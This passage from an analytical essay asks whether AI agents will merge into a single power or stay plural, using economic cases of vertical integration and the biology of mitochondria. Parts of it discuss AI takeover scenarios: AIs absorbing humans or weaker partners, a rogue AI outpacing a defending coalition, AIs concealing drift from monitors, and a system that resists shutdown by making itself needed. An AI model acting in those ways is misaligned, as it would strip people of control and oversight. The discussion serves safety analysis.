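Branwen's argument is therefore a good reason to want rivals, though perhaps only a few. Branwen accepts that organisations can rely less on the outside test as their planning improves, but argues that they still need it as long as their internal targets differ at all from what they really need. Needing a test doesn't guarantee that there will be one, however. An organisation that has absorbed all its competitors may get steadily worse for a long time before anything stops it. The Soviet Union, for example, lasted about seventy years.

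### Why one type does not take over

Competition does not always leave one winner. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, gives the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet exist in a great many kinds. One reason is that each further improvement in the same ability tends to bring a smaller gain. Energy spent on one ability is also unavailable for others, and every new species creates openings for more.

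Millidge puts most weight on frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. Suppose one type of trading agent earns 10 − 8*p*, where *p* is its share of all agents, and every other type earns 6. While the first type is rare, it earns almost 10, so it spreads. At half the population it earns 6, the same as the rest, and if it spreads any further it earns less. Its earnings fall because its success attracts specialists that exploit it. If most companies negotiate through the same model, for example, someone can profit by building an agent that exploits that model's habits.

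Millidge compares this to coalition politics, in which the others band together against whoever is taking over. An agent stronger than any one of its rivals can still be weaker than all of them combined.

AI may not follow the biological pattern, however. Developers can retrain a model when a specialist finds its weakness, whereas a species can't redesign itself. A commenter on the talk added that an AGI that gains more chips can run more copies of itself, which can then go after still more chips. In the example, earnings would then no longer fall as *p* rises. Variety can also exist inside a single agent, just as an animal has both liver cells and nerve cells. Millidge expects specialisation to go further inside a merged mind than outside it, because the parts would no longer have to cope with everything alone.

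Millidge admits that AIs might merge instead of trading and that coordination costs might disappear. A singleton could then be the final outcome, because there would be no way out of it. But Millidge points out that no signal travels faster than light, so a mind spread over a sphere around a star might manage one thought every few minutes. If it sent a colony to Alpha Centauri, each message would take more than four years to arrive, so the colony would have to make its own decisions and might come to want different things. Easier merging would not shorten the distance, but on Earth the delays are too small to keep agents separate.

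### Merging by degrees

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects AIs' ability to coordinate to improve gradually and to vary from one AI to another. He objects to arguments that treat this ability as practically unlimited from the start. He expects some AIs to eventually coordinate much better than people do, but not simply because they are more intelligent. He also expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, before any group of AIs can act as a flawless coalition.

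In the meantime, Barnett expects AIs with different values to use laws, compromise and trade, because these usually take fewer resources than fighting, even for a powerful agent. A group that coordinates unusually well would not necessarily bring down the legal system. If power starts to concentrate, people should be able to see it coming and pull back before the harm becomes extreme.

One reply was that gradual progress can still end with advanced AIs acting as a single agent, and that the limits of current AIs are weak evidence about later ones. Barnett answered that gradual progress makes the problem much easier to handle, even if it ends in the same place. His argument is about how much warning people will get, and it doesn't settle whether advanced AIs will eventually act as a single agent.

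A smooth improvement in ability can also have sudden effects. If two AIs expect to spend £4,000 on dealing with each other, they should stay separate when a joint successor costs £4,100 and merge when it costs £3,900. Different pairs would reach that point at different times, starting with those that have the longest and most expensive relationships. That fits Barnett's picture of a gradual concentration that people could watch, but people would also have to be willing to stop it despite the competitive pressure that Dai expects.

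Cheap contracts alone don't show that separate agents will keep trading, because AI may also make it cheaper for a buyer to run its supplier's business. Those who expect trade to last therefore have to show that partners will stay separate even if integration is cheap too.

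## The case for absorption, and the case for unions that keep their parts

If integration becomes easy, a weaker partner's future depends on whether the stronger one still has a reason to keep it. Some people expect the stronger agent to take over whatever it needs and drop the rest. Others expect partners to combine into larger wholes while keeping some independence. Both views appear in a published conversation between Tang and plex, a pseudonymous writer who has worked in AI safety for about a decade. They mostly discuss humans as the weaker party, but much of the reasoning applies to any weak agent that deals with a strong one.

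### Why a stronger agent might drop its partner

In plex's description, an agent looks ahead at possible futures and steers towards the ones it prefers. A stronger agent sees further and steers better. It can also steer towards futures in which it can steer even better, for example because it controls more computers, so its lead grows. Weaker agents gradually lose the ability to protect their remaining influence.

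Strong agents also compete with each other, and plex illustrates this with the Minds, the AIs that run spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. If Minds competed for power, those that used fewer resources to look after humans would slowly outgrow those that used more. A rule that every ship must carry 100,000 conscious humans would do little to change this, because each Mind would comply using as few resources as it could.

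Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and each would grow by 10% a year if it reinvested everything. One spends a tenth of its yearly gain on a weaker partner that contributes nothing, so it grows by 9%. After 100 years, the AI with the partner holds 29% of the two AIs' combined resources, and after 500 years about 1%. It would not fall behind if the partner's work produced as much as the AI spent on it. Being needed therefore protects a weak partner only until someone finds a way to get the same work done with fewer resources.

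But the generous AI in this example never gets poorer, and after a century it has more than 5,000 times what it started with. Its shrinking share hurts it only if the larger AI can use its size to take things from it. The argument therefore also assumes that nobody can stop the larger AI. Plex likewise blames the lack of a unified body at the top that punishes defectors. In the novels, the other Minds would unite against one that did something repulsive, so plex counts the Culture as a kind of singleton with merged values. Tang agreed that a community that looks after its members can lose to an aggressor that spends nothing on such care, if nobody can punish the aggressor.

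Strong agents can merge voluntarily with each other and still absorb weak ones. In a comment on Tang's *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, the text of a talk at Google DeepMind, plex predicted that rival AIs could combine their values to their mutual benefit, but would probably shut out humans, who could not easily take part and would have less to offer. Another commenter thought that humans could offer AIs access to human collective intelligence on condition that the AIs follow certain rules. That would work as long as the access was worth more to the AIs than breaking the rules.

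This could happen without a sudden seizure of power. People may hand over one decision after another because it is convenient and helps them compete, and plex thinks the whole process could take only a few years. Barnett expects people to pull back in time, but that would be harder if every step looked like an ordinary business decision.

### Single from outside, plural inside

Tang accepts much of this, agreeing that by default an agent that maximises beats one that is content with enough, and that loose symbiosis between separate partners eventually ends with one taking over. Tang hopes that symbiogenesis, in which the partners form a new whole, is more stable. Tang suggests that a mitochondrion still has agency in some sense and that the outer cell represents it. At the Kyoto conference, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas had presented a theory of wholes that, in Tang's words,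 look "singleton-ish" from outside and "multipolar-ish" inside.

plex thinks that humans in the mitochondrion's position would be basically irrelevant, and that people today would find this horrifying. But "irrelevant" is the wrong word for mitochondria, because a cell is badly impaired without them, even though they have almost no control over what it does. An AI agent inside a larger one might not even be indispensable, because the larger agent could copy its abilities and delete it.

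Tang's practical proposal seems to keep the AIs more separate than the mitochondrion example suggests. Tang wants many local AIs called Kami, after the guardian spirits of Shinto. The Kami of a river would look after the river and not seek to run the forest. Its builders would cap its resources, give it an expiry date, bind it to pacts against expansion and require a fresh democratic decision before it took on anything new. The Kami would deal with each other under shared rules, and people could audit them, contest their decisions or leave. Each person would belong to several communities, so no single Kami could dominate anyone's whole life.

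Tang also argues that slow humans can influence fast machines, citing the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that crops domesticated farmers while farmers domesticated them. Tang offers this as a case of a slower community aligning a faster one. According to Tang, a good system would also step back once people needed it less, while the most dangerous kind resists shutdown by finding new reasons for people to keep using it.

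Plex doubts the limits because a capable system that can modify itself tends to seek more influence, and companies would earn more from AIs without limits. Tang replied that people did stop making Freon, the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Plex said they had reasonable replacements and stopping cost them little. Tang answered that the Montreal Protocol set its deadline before the replacements were commercially viable, which forced companies to develop them. Tang's point about the order of events is good, but a country that cheated on AI limits might become able to overpower the others, a much larger gain than the cheaper refrigerators that came from cheating on Freon.

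A commenter on the talk made the same objection in game-theoretic terms: if everyone else's AIs have limits, a group that removes its own gains a huge advantage. Tang conceded this where attack is easier than defence, and wants to develop technology that makes defence easier. Suppose ten equal members will defend each other against a rogue AI that starts out as strong as one of them. If the rogue doubles its strength relative to theirs every year, it matches all ten together in a little over three years. If each unit of defence can stop four units of attack, the rogue needs a little over five years. Better defence gives the members two more years, but they still have to notice the rogue and act before it matches them.

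### A soup of random programs

Agüera y Arcas's theory draws on an experiment with very short computer programs. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. They mainly used a language in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program and cut it in two again. A program could overwrite itself and its partner as it ran. The researchers gave the programs no goal or reward.

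In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues switched off random mutation and fixed the pairings in advance, self-copying programs took over in about half the runs. Lucky starting strings explain very few of the takeovers, since only 3 in 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds. The researchers also tried a language called SUBLEQ, where no self-copying program appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest one they could write by hand was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by chance.

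Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), a talk announcement, presents these results as evidence that digital life evolves through symbiogenesis, with small replicators merging into bigger ones, rather than through random mutation and selection. Some of the results fit this account. In a version that used another language, a one-byte replicator came first, and replicators that copied the whole string then built on it.

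Later work by the same Google team, again including Agüera y Arcas, undercuts the stronger claim. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that detects a replicator when it first appears, whereas the earlier experiment could only detect a takeover. The interacting soup went through about 5 million programs, on average, before producing a replicator. The team also tested random strings that never interacted and so could not have merged. Purely random strings took 29 million, but those in which about half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000, and one further adjustment reduced that to 94,000.

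Knierim and colleagues then blocked merging directly. They counted a merger whenever neighbouring bytes were copied together for the first time, and cancelled any interaction that stacked too many mergers on top of one another. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest of the ordinary limits, but they no longer took over the soup. So in this system replicators can arise without merging, but merging affects how they spread.

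It is also doubtful that the spreading counts as union. A replicator copies itself over its partner, which the 2024 paper calls "food", so one replicator and one other program become two replicators. Among AI agents, this would mean one agent absorbing another by replacing it with a copy of itself. When programs on a grid could meet only their neighbours, one replicator took over the whole grid, but some variety returned later as several slightly different replicators competed for it.

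The programs have no aims, so they cannot negotiate, refuse a partner or punish one. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that they also can't change the rules of the soup, because the interpreter that runs them is fixed. A powerful AI agent might well change the rules. The experiment therefore gives Tang an example of larger structures spreading without a designer, but no evidence that a weaker partner with interests of its own would do well inside one.

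### Super-minds and mind cancer

In Millidge's picture, AIs form "super-minds", many minds linked so closely that they act as one. Unlike the programs in the soup, these AIs can decide whether to join. A super-mind that cared only about paperclips would struggle to recruit minds that don't care about paperclips, so Millidge expects the successful ones to offer values that many minds can share. His model is liberalism, which lets people live as they like within broad limits. Societies that adopted it could cooperate on a large scale, and in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries they outcompeted most others.

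An AI might join a super-mind without sharing its values, though, if the super-mind gave a small weight to the AI's own aims. More importantly, a super-mind has to attract members only if it can't take what they have. Millidge lists roughly equal power as a condition for cooperative values to evolve. He also accepts, in reply to a commenter, that cooperation among AIs need not include humans.

Millidge estimates that an Earth-sized mind could still think about as fast as a person, but signal delays between stars would limit how far a super-mind could spread. Beyond some distance, its colonies might drift so far from its original values that founding another would no longer be worthwhile. The maximum size of a mind with coherent values would then depend on how well it can align its successors.

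Even nearby parts of a super-mind may start to act for themselves. Millidge calls members that go back to reproducing for themselves, as tumour cells do, "mind cancer". Alignment would be the super-mind's defence against it. plex made the same comparison in objecting to Tang's local stewards, worrying that changes that each look good locally could add up to a cancer in the whole system.

A defence like this depends on detection, which Millidge and plex disagree about. Millidge thinks AIs might read each other's code and internal states so well that deception becomes nearly impossible. Plex thinks it is much easier to conceal how far an AI has moved towards unlimited competition than to detect it. If breaking the rules gains an AI 10 and the others catch it one time in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 200 to deter it. If they always catch it, the penalty only has to exceed 10. Good monitoring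 would therefore let a union manage with mild punishments. But it would also make it easy to find members who merely disagree, and the union could use its power to remove harmful members against them too.

### Humans and AI as one individual

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have applied the comparison with cells to people. MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) reproduces the opening of their *PNAS* article, in which they argue that humans and AI could come to depend on each other so much that they function as one "evolutionary individual", meaning that natural selection acts on the combination as a whole. The AI they describe is spread throughout society and does not reproduce. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) outlines a division of labour in which humans would provide reproduction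 and energy, and AI would be the centre for information.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) holds that for mutual dependence to produce a new individual in this sense, the human–AI combinations must also differ from one another, reproduce as combinations, and pass on the differences that affect their success. An AI that never reproduces can change which humans do well, but it stays largely outside the definition if the combination has no offspring. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes a simple way to meet the condition by copying the algorithms on the parents' AI devices to their children's devices.

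Companies compete but don't normally have offspring, though AI might change that. Rainey imagines a company whose routines, knowledge and ways of deciding are stored in a portable AI system. Someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit people to work with it, and the new company would resemble its parent. Competition would favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and those companies would probably hire and keep staff who followed the AI's routines.

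Rainey calls the analysis speculative, but says that in every known transition the parts lost much of their autonomy, and the partner that started the process did not necessarily end up in charge. Humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg sounds calmer in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's announcement, observing that earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. That is a point in favour of the whole, but its stability does not mean that its parts do well.

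### Whether a part can leave

Tang's stewards come with a right to leave, but that right is only as useful as an agent's alternatives outside the union. Suppose an agent earns 10 alone and 15 in a union. If, after years of specialising, it could earn only 2 alone, the union could cut its pay to 3 and it would still stay. In biology, too, units that depend on others for an essential function typically lose the ability to live without them, according to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*. Unlike a bacterium, an AI agent could store a copy of itself from before it joined, but the copy would need computers to run on and customers who still wanted its services.

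Millidge's slime mould model avoids this problem. Minds could combine for a particular purpose and then separate, and a true super-mind might never form. But each mind would have to remain able to live alone, so it would not develop the deep specialisation that Millidge expects inside a permanent union. Temporary unions may therefore treat their members better and still be outcompeted by permanent ones, so plex's argument about burdensome partners applies again.

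Overlapping memberships might protect members with fewer drawbacks. A commenter on Millidge's talk thought that people benefit from belonging to many communities at once, which the parts of a cell cannot do, and Tang relies on the same idea. A baker who supplies ten restaurants can specialise completely and still survive losing one of them. But if the restaurants merge, the baker has only one customer, and on Dai's account the restaurants have the same reason to merge as any other agents that keep dealing with each other.

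## How dependence between firms has ended

Economists expect firms that depend on each other to merge mainly because of relationship-specific investments. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, defines specific assets as those worth significantly more inside one trading relationship than outside it. For example, a baker with only one customer is in a weak position to bargain over the price of bread, and his position is weaker still if he has just bought an oven for a loaf that nobody else wants.

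### Hold-up

Suppose a supplier spends £60,000 on a tool that makes a part for one carmaker. Running the tool costs another £20,000, and the carmaker has agreed to pay £100,000 for the parts, so the supplier expects to earn £20,000. If nobody else would pay more than £10,000 for the tool once the supplier has bought it, making the parts is better for the supplier than selling the tool at any price above £30,000, the sum of the running costs and the resale value. The carmaker can therefore claim that business is bad and push the price down to about £30,000. The supplier will accept and lose about £50,000 overall.

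This is called hold-up. The amount at risk is £70,000, the gap between the agreed price and the lowest one the supplier would accept. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) called this amount an appropriable quasi-rent. It would be smaller if a second carmaker could use the same parts. If that carmaker would pay £65,000, the first could not push the price below that, and only £35,000 would be at risk. The problem can arise even in a competitive market. Twenty suppliers may bid for the order, but after one of them has bought the tool, neither it nor the carmaker can easily switch to another partner.

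Suppliers can do the same to their customers. A supplier can claim that its machines have broken down and ask for more money, knowing that the assembly line will stop without the parts. A court might eventually award damages, but the line would stand idle in the meantime. Klein and colleagues used this risk to explain who owns printing presses. A newspaper has to come out on time and be printed close to its readers, so it can't easily switch presses, and newspaper publishers generally own theirs. Book publishers plan further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country, and generally own none. Magazine publishers are in between, and tend to sign long contracts with outside printers.

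Hold-up can do damage even if nobody attempts it. A supplier that expects it won't buy the tool, or will buy a less efficient one that also suits other customers. A carmaker may pay for spare capacity as a precaution. A company that owned both the tool and the car factory would have no reason to exploit itself, so Klein and colleagues predicted that firms would be more likely to merge as the amount at risk grew. They admitted that this prediction also assumes that higher stakes raise the cost of contracts more than the cost of running a combined company.

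Williamson's version of the argument relies on the law. Freeland (2000) explains in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* that, in this version, courts will hear a dispute between two companies over prices or the site of a factory, but they leave the same dispute between two divisions of one company to its managers, who have the authority to settle it after a merger.

Coase had thought of hold-up in 1932, while touring American factories as a student, but the businessmen he asked about it were unimpressed. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Coase (2000) recalls that they knew of contracts that dealt with it. A customer could buy the special equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant. In the example above, the carmaker would pay the £60,000 for the tool, so the supplier would have none of its own money tied up in it.

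Coase also visited A. O. Smith, which made car frames mainly for General Motors (GM) on equipment that was largely useless for anyone else's cars. He later learned that the two companies had worked together well for decades without merging. Högberg's *On the Analysis of Vertical Integration* describes a more recent case in which assets specialized to one relationship did not lead to a merger, and argues that cooperation can work better than ownership.

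### What a merger costs the side that sells

The property-rights theory of the firm explains why a merger can do harm even when the two sides bargain without difficulty. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed it in 1986, and Hart developed it with John Moore in 1990. No contract covers every situation, and an asset's owner decides what happens to it in the situations the contract leaves out. The theory's main point, as *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) summarises it, is that this control affects how much people invest beforehand. A merger gives the buyer control that the seller loses, so it encourages the buyer to invest and discourages the seller.

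Take a car designer and a body maker who each own a workshop. Each can spend £20,000 on learning something that will add £30,000 to their joint earnings. They can't write the learning into a contract, so they bargain over the money later. Each gets what they could have earned alone, plus half of whatever they gain by cooperating. If someone who invests could earn *x* of the extra £30,000 without the other, the investment brings that person

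*x* + ½(30,000 − *x*) = 15,000 + ½*x*

Someone who owns one workshop might be able to earn £14,000 of the extra money alone. Investing then brings them £22,000, which is more than it costs, so the designer and the body maker both invest and together gain £20,000 after costs. If the designer buys the body maker's workshop, the designer could earn £24,000 alone, gets £27,000 and still invests. Without a workshop to fall back on, the body maker would get only £15,000, which is less than the investment costs, and so doesn't invest. Their joint gain falls to £10,000, even though they never had trouble reaching an agreement.

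The result changes if the workshops are of little use separately. If someone with one workshop could earn only £4,000 of the extra money alone, the investment would bring in £17,000, and neither of them would make it. If one person owned both workshops, at least the owner would make it. The theory predicts mergers where two sets of assets are nearly worthless apart, and separate ownership where each side's own effort matters a lot. It assumes that the body maker still has interests of their own after selling, which would not be true of an AI that had merged into a successor of the kind Dai described.

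### General Motors and Fisher Body

Economists have argued about hold-up mainly by studying one merger, between General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body. Fisher, run by six brothers, was the largest maker of car bodies in the United States. In 1919 GM bought 60% of Fisher's shares and agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at a time when most cars were open. GM would pay Fisher's costs, not counting interest on capital, plus 17.6%. The shares did not give GM control, because a voting trust left the brothers in charge for five years. In 1926 GM bought the other 40%.

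Klein and colleagues presented this as a merger caused by hold-up. The contract stopped GM from exploiting Fisher by taking its orders elsewhere, but it also committed GM to buying from Fisher. They wrote that when demand for closed bodies rose sharply, Fisher's prices became too high and it refused to build plants next to GM's, and GM eventually found the arrangement intolerable. Klein later added that Fisher deliberately used too much labour, because every dollar of wages earned it another 17.6 cents.

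Coase found that Fisher had built most of its new plants near GM factories, in places such as Flint, Lansing and St Louis, and that GM had paid for at least some of them. He also thought it ludicrous that the Fisher brothers would have cheated GM while holding some of its most senior jobs. Three of them were on its board by 1924. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, likewise found that the two companies had trusted each other before the merger.

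In his reply, *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Klein (2000) accepted that the contract had worked well until 1924. He counted 14 assembly plants that Fisher built or bought between 1919 and 1924, 12 of them near GM's. He now dated the hold-up to 1925. GM's output rose by 42% that year and by 48% the next, and buyers were switching to closed cars, so Fisher's sales of closed bodies to GM roughly tripled in two years. GM wanted a large new body plant beside its Buick factory in Flint. Fisher kept making Buick bodies in Detroit, 57 miles away, and could add its 17.6% markup to the extra transport and handling costs. Alfred Sloan, then GM's president, later testified that buying the rest of Fisher had been "a must".

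Coase seems right that the Flint dispute was an ordinary business disagreement. Fisher also supplied Chrysler from Detroit. A plant in Flint would have been much less useful for supplying Fisher's other customers, and the contract with GM had only four years left. Klein himself agreed that the plant would have exposed Fisher to hold-up by GM once the contract ended. Fisher's refusal to build it looks at least as much like an attempt to protect itself as an attempt to exploit GM.

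In a later article, quoted in the blog post *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase*, Klein (2007) dated the hold-up to 1922, when GM wanted body plants beside its Chevrolet factories. Brooks (2020), in *The holdup game*, answers that GM and Fisher each financed three of the six plants, and that the contract did not specify who should pay for them. Brooks had been Coase's research assistant on the case, so he is not a neutral judge. But he makes a good point that the dispute could never have settled the main question, because one merger from the 1920s can't show how often hold-up causes mergers. Coase always accepted that it might sometimes do so, but he doubted that it often did.

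Freeland has a more convincing explanation of why GM bought the company. GM wanted to keep the Fisher brothers, who knew how to design closed bodies and were no longer under contract to stay. It was also starting to bring out new models every year, so its engineers had to design the body and chassis together. And it disliked Fisher expanding to serve Chrysler while Chevrolet was short of bodies. After the merger, GM's rivals stopped buying from Fisher. One of them, Hudson, had to buy its own body plants, which was a large part of why its profits fell from $21.4 million to $5.4 million in a year.

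The merger settled the Flint dispute within months, since GM could now decide to put a body plant there. But it gave GM much less power over the brothers, who kept the body division apart from the rest of the company. Eight years later, other GM managers still knew little about making bodies. By then the brothers had lost most of their money in the Depression. In 1934 all six threatened to leave together unless they could buy GM shares at a fixed price. Executives at GM and its largest shareholder, DuPont, thought the demand was close to a hold-up, but they gave in and offered the brothers 100,000 shares from their own holdings. Freeland finds clear evidence that the brothers held up GM as its employees, but none that they did so while they ran a separate company.

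### Evidence from many firms

Other economists have compared many deals to see which ones firms bring in-house. In *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, Monteverde and Teece (1982) recorded whether GM and Ford made each of 133 car parts themselves. They used a probit model to estimate how each feature of a part changed the probability that the carmaker made it. The carmakers were more likely to make a part themselves if it took a lot of engineering work to develop. The paper's conclusion, excerpted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022), gives the reason. A supplier that helps to develop a part before production learns things that no rival knows, and can exploit that lead later.

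This is good evidence that specific investments encourage integration, and it suggests that know-how matters as well as machinery. But it doesn't prove that the carmakers were afraid of hold-up. Parts that need a lot of engineering also need a lot of discussion between engineers, which may be easier inside one company.

Paul Joskow studied coal-burning power stations. Some stand beside a mine and were designed to burn its coal, while others buy from several mines by rail. Neighbouring stations and mines depend heavily on each other, and Joskow found that they were much more likely to have the same owner. Many still stayed separate and signed contracts instead, often for 20 years or more, with formulas for adjusting the price. In a sample of nearly 300 coal contracts, he found that firms committed themselves for longer when they had made investments specific to their trading partner.

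So close dependence led to long commitments, and ownership was only one way to make them. Coal probably suits contracts unusually well, because a laboratory can measure its heat and sulphur content and next year's coal will be much like this year's. Car bodies were harder to specify in a contract, since nobody in 1919 could have described what would be fashionable in 1926.

In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) studied American goods producers that owned both an "upstream" plant and a "downstream" plant that could use its products. About half of the upstream plants reported no shipments to downstream plants in the same company, which would be very surprising if companies owned suppliers mainly to secure parts. Atalay and colleagues suggest that companies buy plants to share intangible things such as good management. Consistent with this, they found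 that a plant becomes more like its new owner's other plants after a takeover.

In 2007 Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade reviewed several decades of this research. They found strong support for the link between specific investments and integration, but much less direct evidence on the property-rights theory. That theory is hard to test because researchers can rarely measure what each side would have invested under a different owner.

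However, most of these studies test only whether integration is more common in deals that involve more specific investments, not whether most such deals lead to integration. If integration rose from 5% of the less specific deals to 15% of the more specific ones, the result would support the theory, but 85% of the more dependent partners would still be separate.

### Boeing's fuselages and ASML's mirrors

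Boeing made its 737 fuselages in Wichita, Kansas, until 2005, when it sold the plant to an investment firm. The plant became Spirit AeroSystems, which was still Boeing's only source of 737 fuselages. Boeing remained by far Spirit's largest customer, though Spirit also found work with Boeing's rival, Airbus.

The arrangement lasted almost twenty years. Then regulators grounded the 737 Max after two crashes, the pandemic cut orders further, and Spirit began to lose money and needed cash from Boeing to keep going. Spirit's fuselages arrived at Boeing's factory with defects. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 in flight. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that faulty rivets from Spirit could be repaired, and that nobody had put back the bolts that held it in place. Six months after the blowout, Boeing agreed to buy Spirit for about $8.3 billion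 including debt, and it completed the purchase in December 2025. Airbus took over the Spirit plants that made parts for its planes.

Accountability probably contributed. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that companies keep work in-house when it is expensive to check and when they can't pass on responsibility for it. They are writing about AI services, but the argument fits Boeing, which had to answer to passengers and regulators for fuselages it had not built.

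ASML and Zeiss depend on each other at least as much. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that print the most advanced computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. The machines need extremely smooth mirrors that only the German optics company Zeiss can make, and Zeiss has no other customer for them. Yet the two have not merged. In 2016 ASML agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors, and promised about €760 million more over six years for research, equipment and other costs. Zeiss kept the rest of the shares and control of the business. By paying for equipment, ASML did roughly what the businessmen had described to Coase.

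### Promises that no court enforces

A relational contract is an understanding that both sides keep because they want to go on doing business together, whether or not a court would enforce it. Klein and colleagues saw this as a major alternative to merging, and cited evidence that companies very rarely rely on legal sanctions against each other.

In the earlier example, the carmaker could gain £70,000 by breaking its word about the price. Suppose its relationship with the supplier is worth £15,000 a year more to it than the next best arrangement. If the relationship has no end in sight and the interest rate is 10%, those future gains are worth £150,000 today, so the carmaker should keep its word. If it plans to drop the model in five years, they are worth only about £57,000, and it should squeeze the supplier now. For a relationship with no fixed end, a promise is safe as long as

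*G* < *P* / *r*

where *G* is the one-off gain from breaking it, *P* is the yearly benefit of carrying on and *r* is the interest rate.

This kind of trust can unravel if both sides know which deal will be their last. Each expects the other to cheat on that deal, so neither has future business to lose by cheating on the one before it, and so on back to the first. Klein and colleagues thought that a company's reputation could prevent this. A good reputation also helps with other customers, and the owners can sell it with the business, so it is still worth protecting when one relationship is about to end.

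Mutual dependence increases both what a firm can gain by cheating its partner and what it will lose if the partner leaves. If ASML squeezed Zeiss, it would endanger its only source of mirrors, and Zeiss would have just as much to lose by squeezing ASML. The *doux commerce* argument works quite well for two firms in that position, but badly when only one side needs the other or when one side may not be around for much longer.

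Klein uses "self-enforcing range" to mean the conditions under which both sides would rather honor a contract's intent. An unexpected shock can push them out of that range. In his account of Fisher Body, the shock was a surge in GM's orders. At Spirit, it was a shortage of money, which mattered because a supplier that may not survive the year has less reason to protect its reputation. Klein argues that the main advantage of a merger is flexibility, since a single owner can change the plan without renegotiating a rigid contract.

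### One buyer, two suppliers

GM depended on A. O. Smith for frames and on Fisher for bodies, but it bought only Fisher. ASML also treated two critical suppliers differently. It took a minority stake in the Zeiss subsidiary, but in 2013 it bought all of Cymer, an American company that made the light source for its machines. Comparing two suppliers of the same buyer gives some idea of what, besides dependence, leads to a merger.

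GM's customers cared less about a car's frame than its body. By the mid-1920s GM was competing on the look of its cars, and it wanted the final say over a design that would change every year. Partners seem more likely to merge when they have to keep redesigning something together and can't describe the result in advance. The coal contracts are consistent with this, since coal hardly changes.

When ASML bought Cymer, Cymer was struggling to make a light source powerful enough for chip factories, and the delay was holding up ASML's whole machine. Spirit was also failing when Boeing bought it back. Zeiss, which ASML did not take over, was delivering what ASML needed. A buyer that can't replace a failing supplier may have little choice but to take charge of it, while a buyer with a reliable supplier has more to lose by interfering.

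A company may also buy a supplier to deny it to rivals, even if the supplier has always behaved perfectly. When GM bought Fisher, it denied its competitors the best source of closed car bodies. Competition authorities try to stop buyers from cutting off rivals in this way, which is one reason Boeing could not keep all the work Spirit did for Airbus.

Finally, the supplier's owners have to be willing to sell. The Fisher brothers held out until GM offered shares worth $136 million for stock that the market valued at $92.3 million. The statutes of the foundation that owns Zeiss forbid it to sell the company, so ASML could never have bought more than the subsidiary, and only with Zeiss's agreement. Firms can refuse an offer because the law protects their property from being taken by a partner without their consent.

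## How dependence between organisms has ended

The history of bacteria that live inside other cells shows where mutual dependence can lead when the partners have no property law and cannot bargain or enforce contracts. Biologists know of only a few cases in which such a bacterium became part of its host, the most famous being mitochondria. In many more cases, the partners have stayed distinct for tens of millions of years, or the host has replaced an old partner with a new one.

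### From waste hydrogen to mitochondria

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion was an alphaproteobacterium, from a large group that still has many free-living species. Its host was probably an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. Together they formed the first eukaryote, the kind of cell with a nucleus that makes up animals, plants and fungi. *Asgard archaea* (Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira, 2026) dates this merger to about two billion years ago.

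In 1998 the biologists William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed that the partnership began with an exchange of waste. In their "hydrogen hypothesis", which *Breaking through a phylogenetic impasse* summarises, the bacterium gave off hydrogen and the archaeon lived on it. The archaeon could manage without the bacterium only while it also had hydrogen from a geological source. *The Key Steps in the Origin of Life* describes how the archaeon then gradually grew around its partner and enclosed it. Once enclosed, the bacterium could no longer reach its own food, so the host had to feed it.

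Genes then moved from the bacterium to the host. When a bacterium inside a cell dies and bursts, pieces of its DNA sometimes end up in the host's chromosomes, and the host can start making the proteins they encode. If the host can also deliver those proteins to the surviving bacteria, the bacteria no longer need their own copies of the genes, which mutations eventually destroy. The ancestor of mitochondria probably had thousands of genes, according to *Multiple origins of endosymbionts in Chlorellaceae*. Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues (2024) report in *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* that no mitochondrion now encodes more than 66 proteins. Plastids, the compartments in which plants and algae photosynthesise, encode at most 240. Most hydrogenosomes, hydrogen-making relatives of mitochondria, have no DNA left, according to *The evolution of early cellular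 systems*.

Delivering the proteins was probably the hard part. Bacteria have machinery for exporting proteins, but it can't simply run in reverse, so mitochondria and plastids needed new machinery to import them. Many biologists therefore use protein import to distinguish an organelle, a working part of the cell, from an endosymbiont, a separate organism living inside it.

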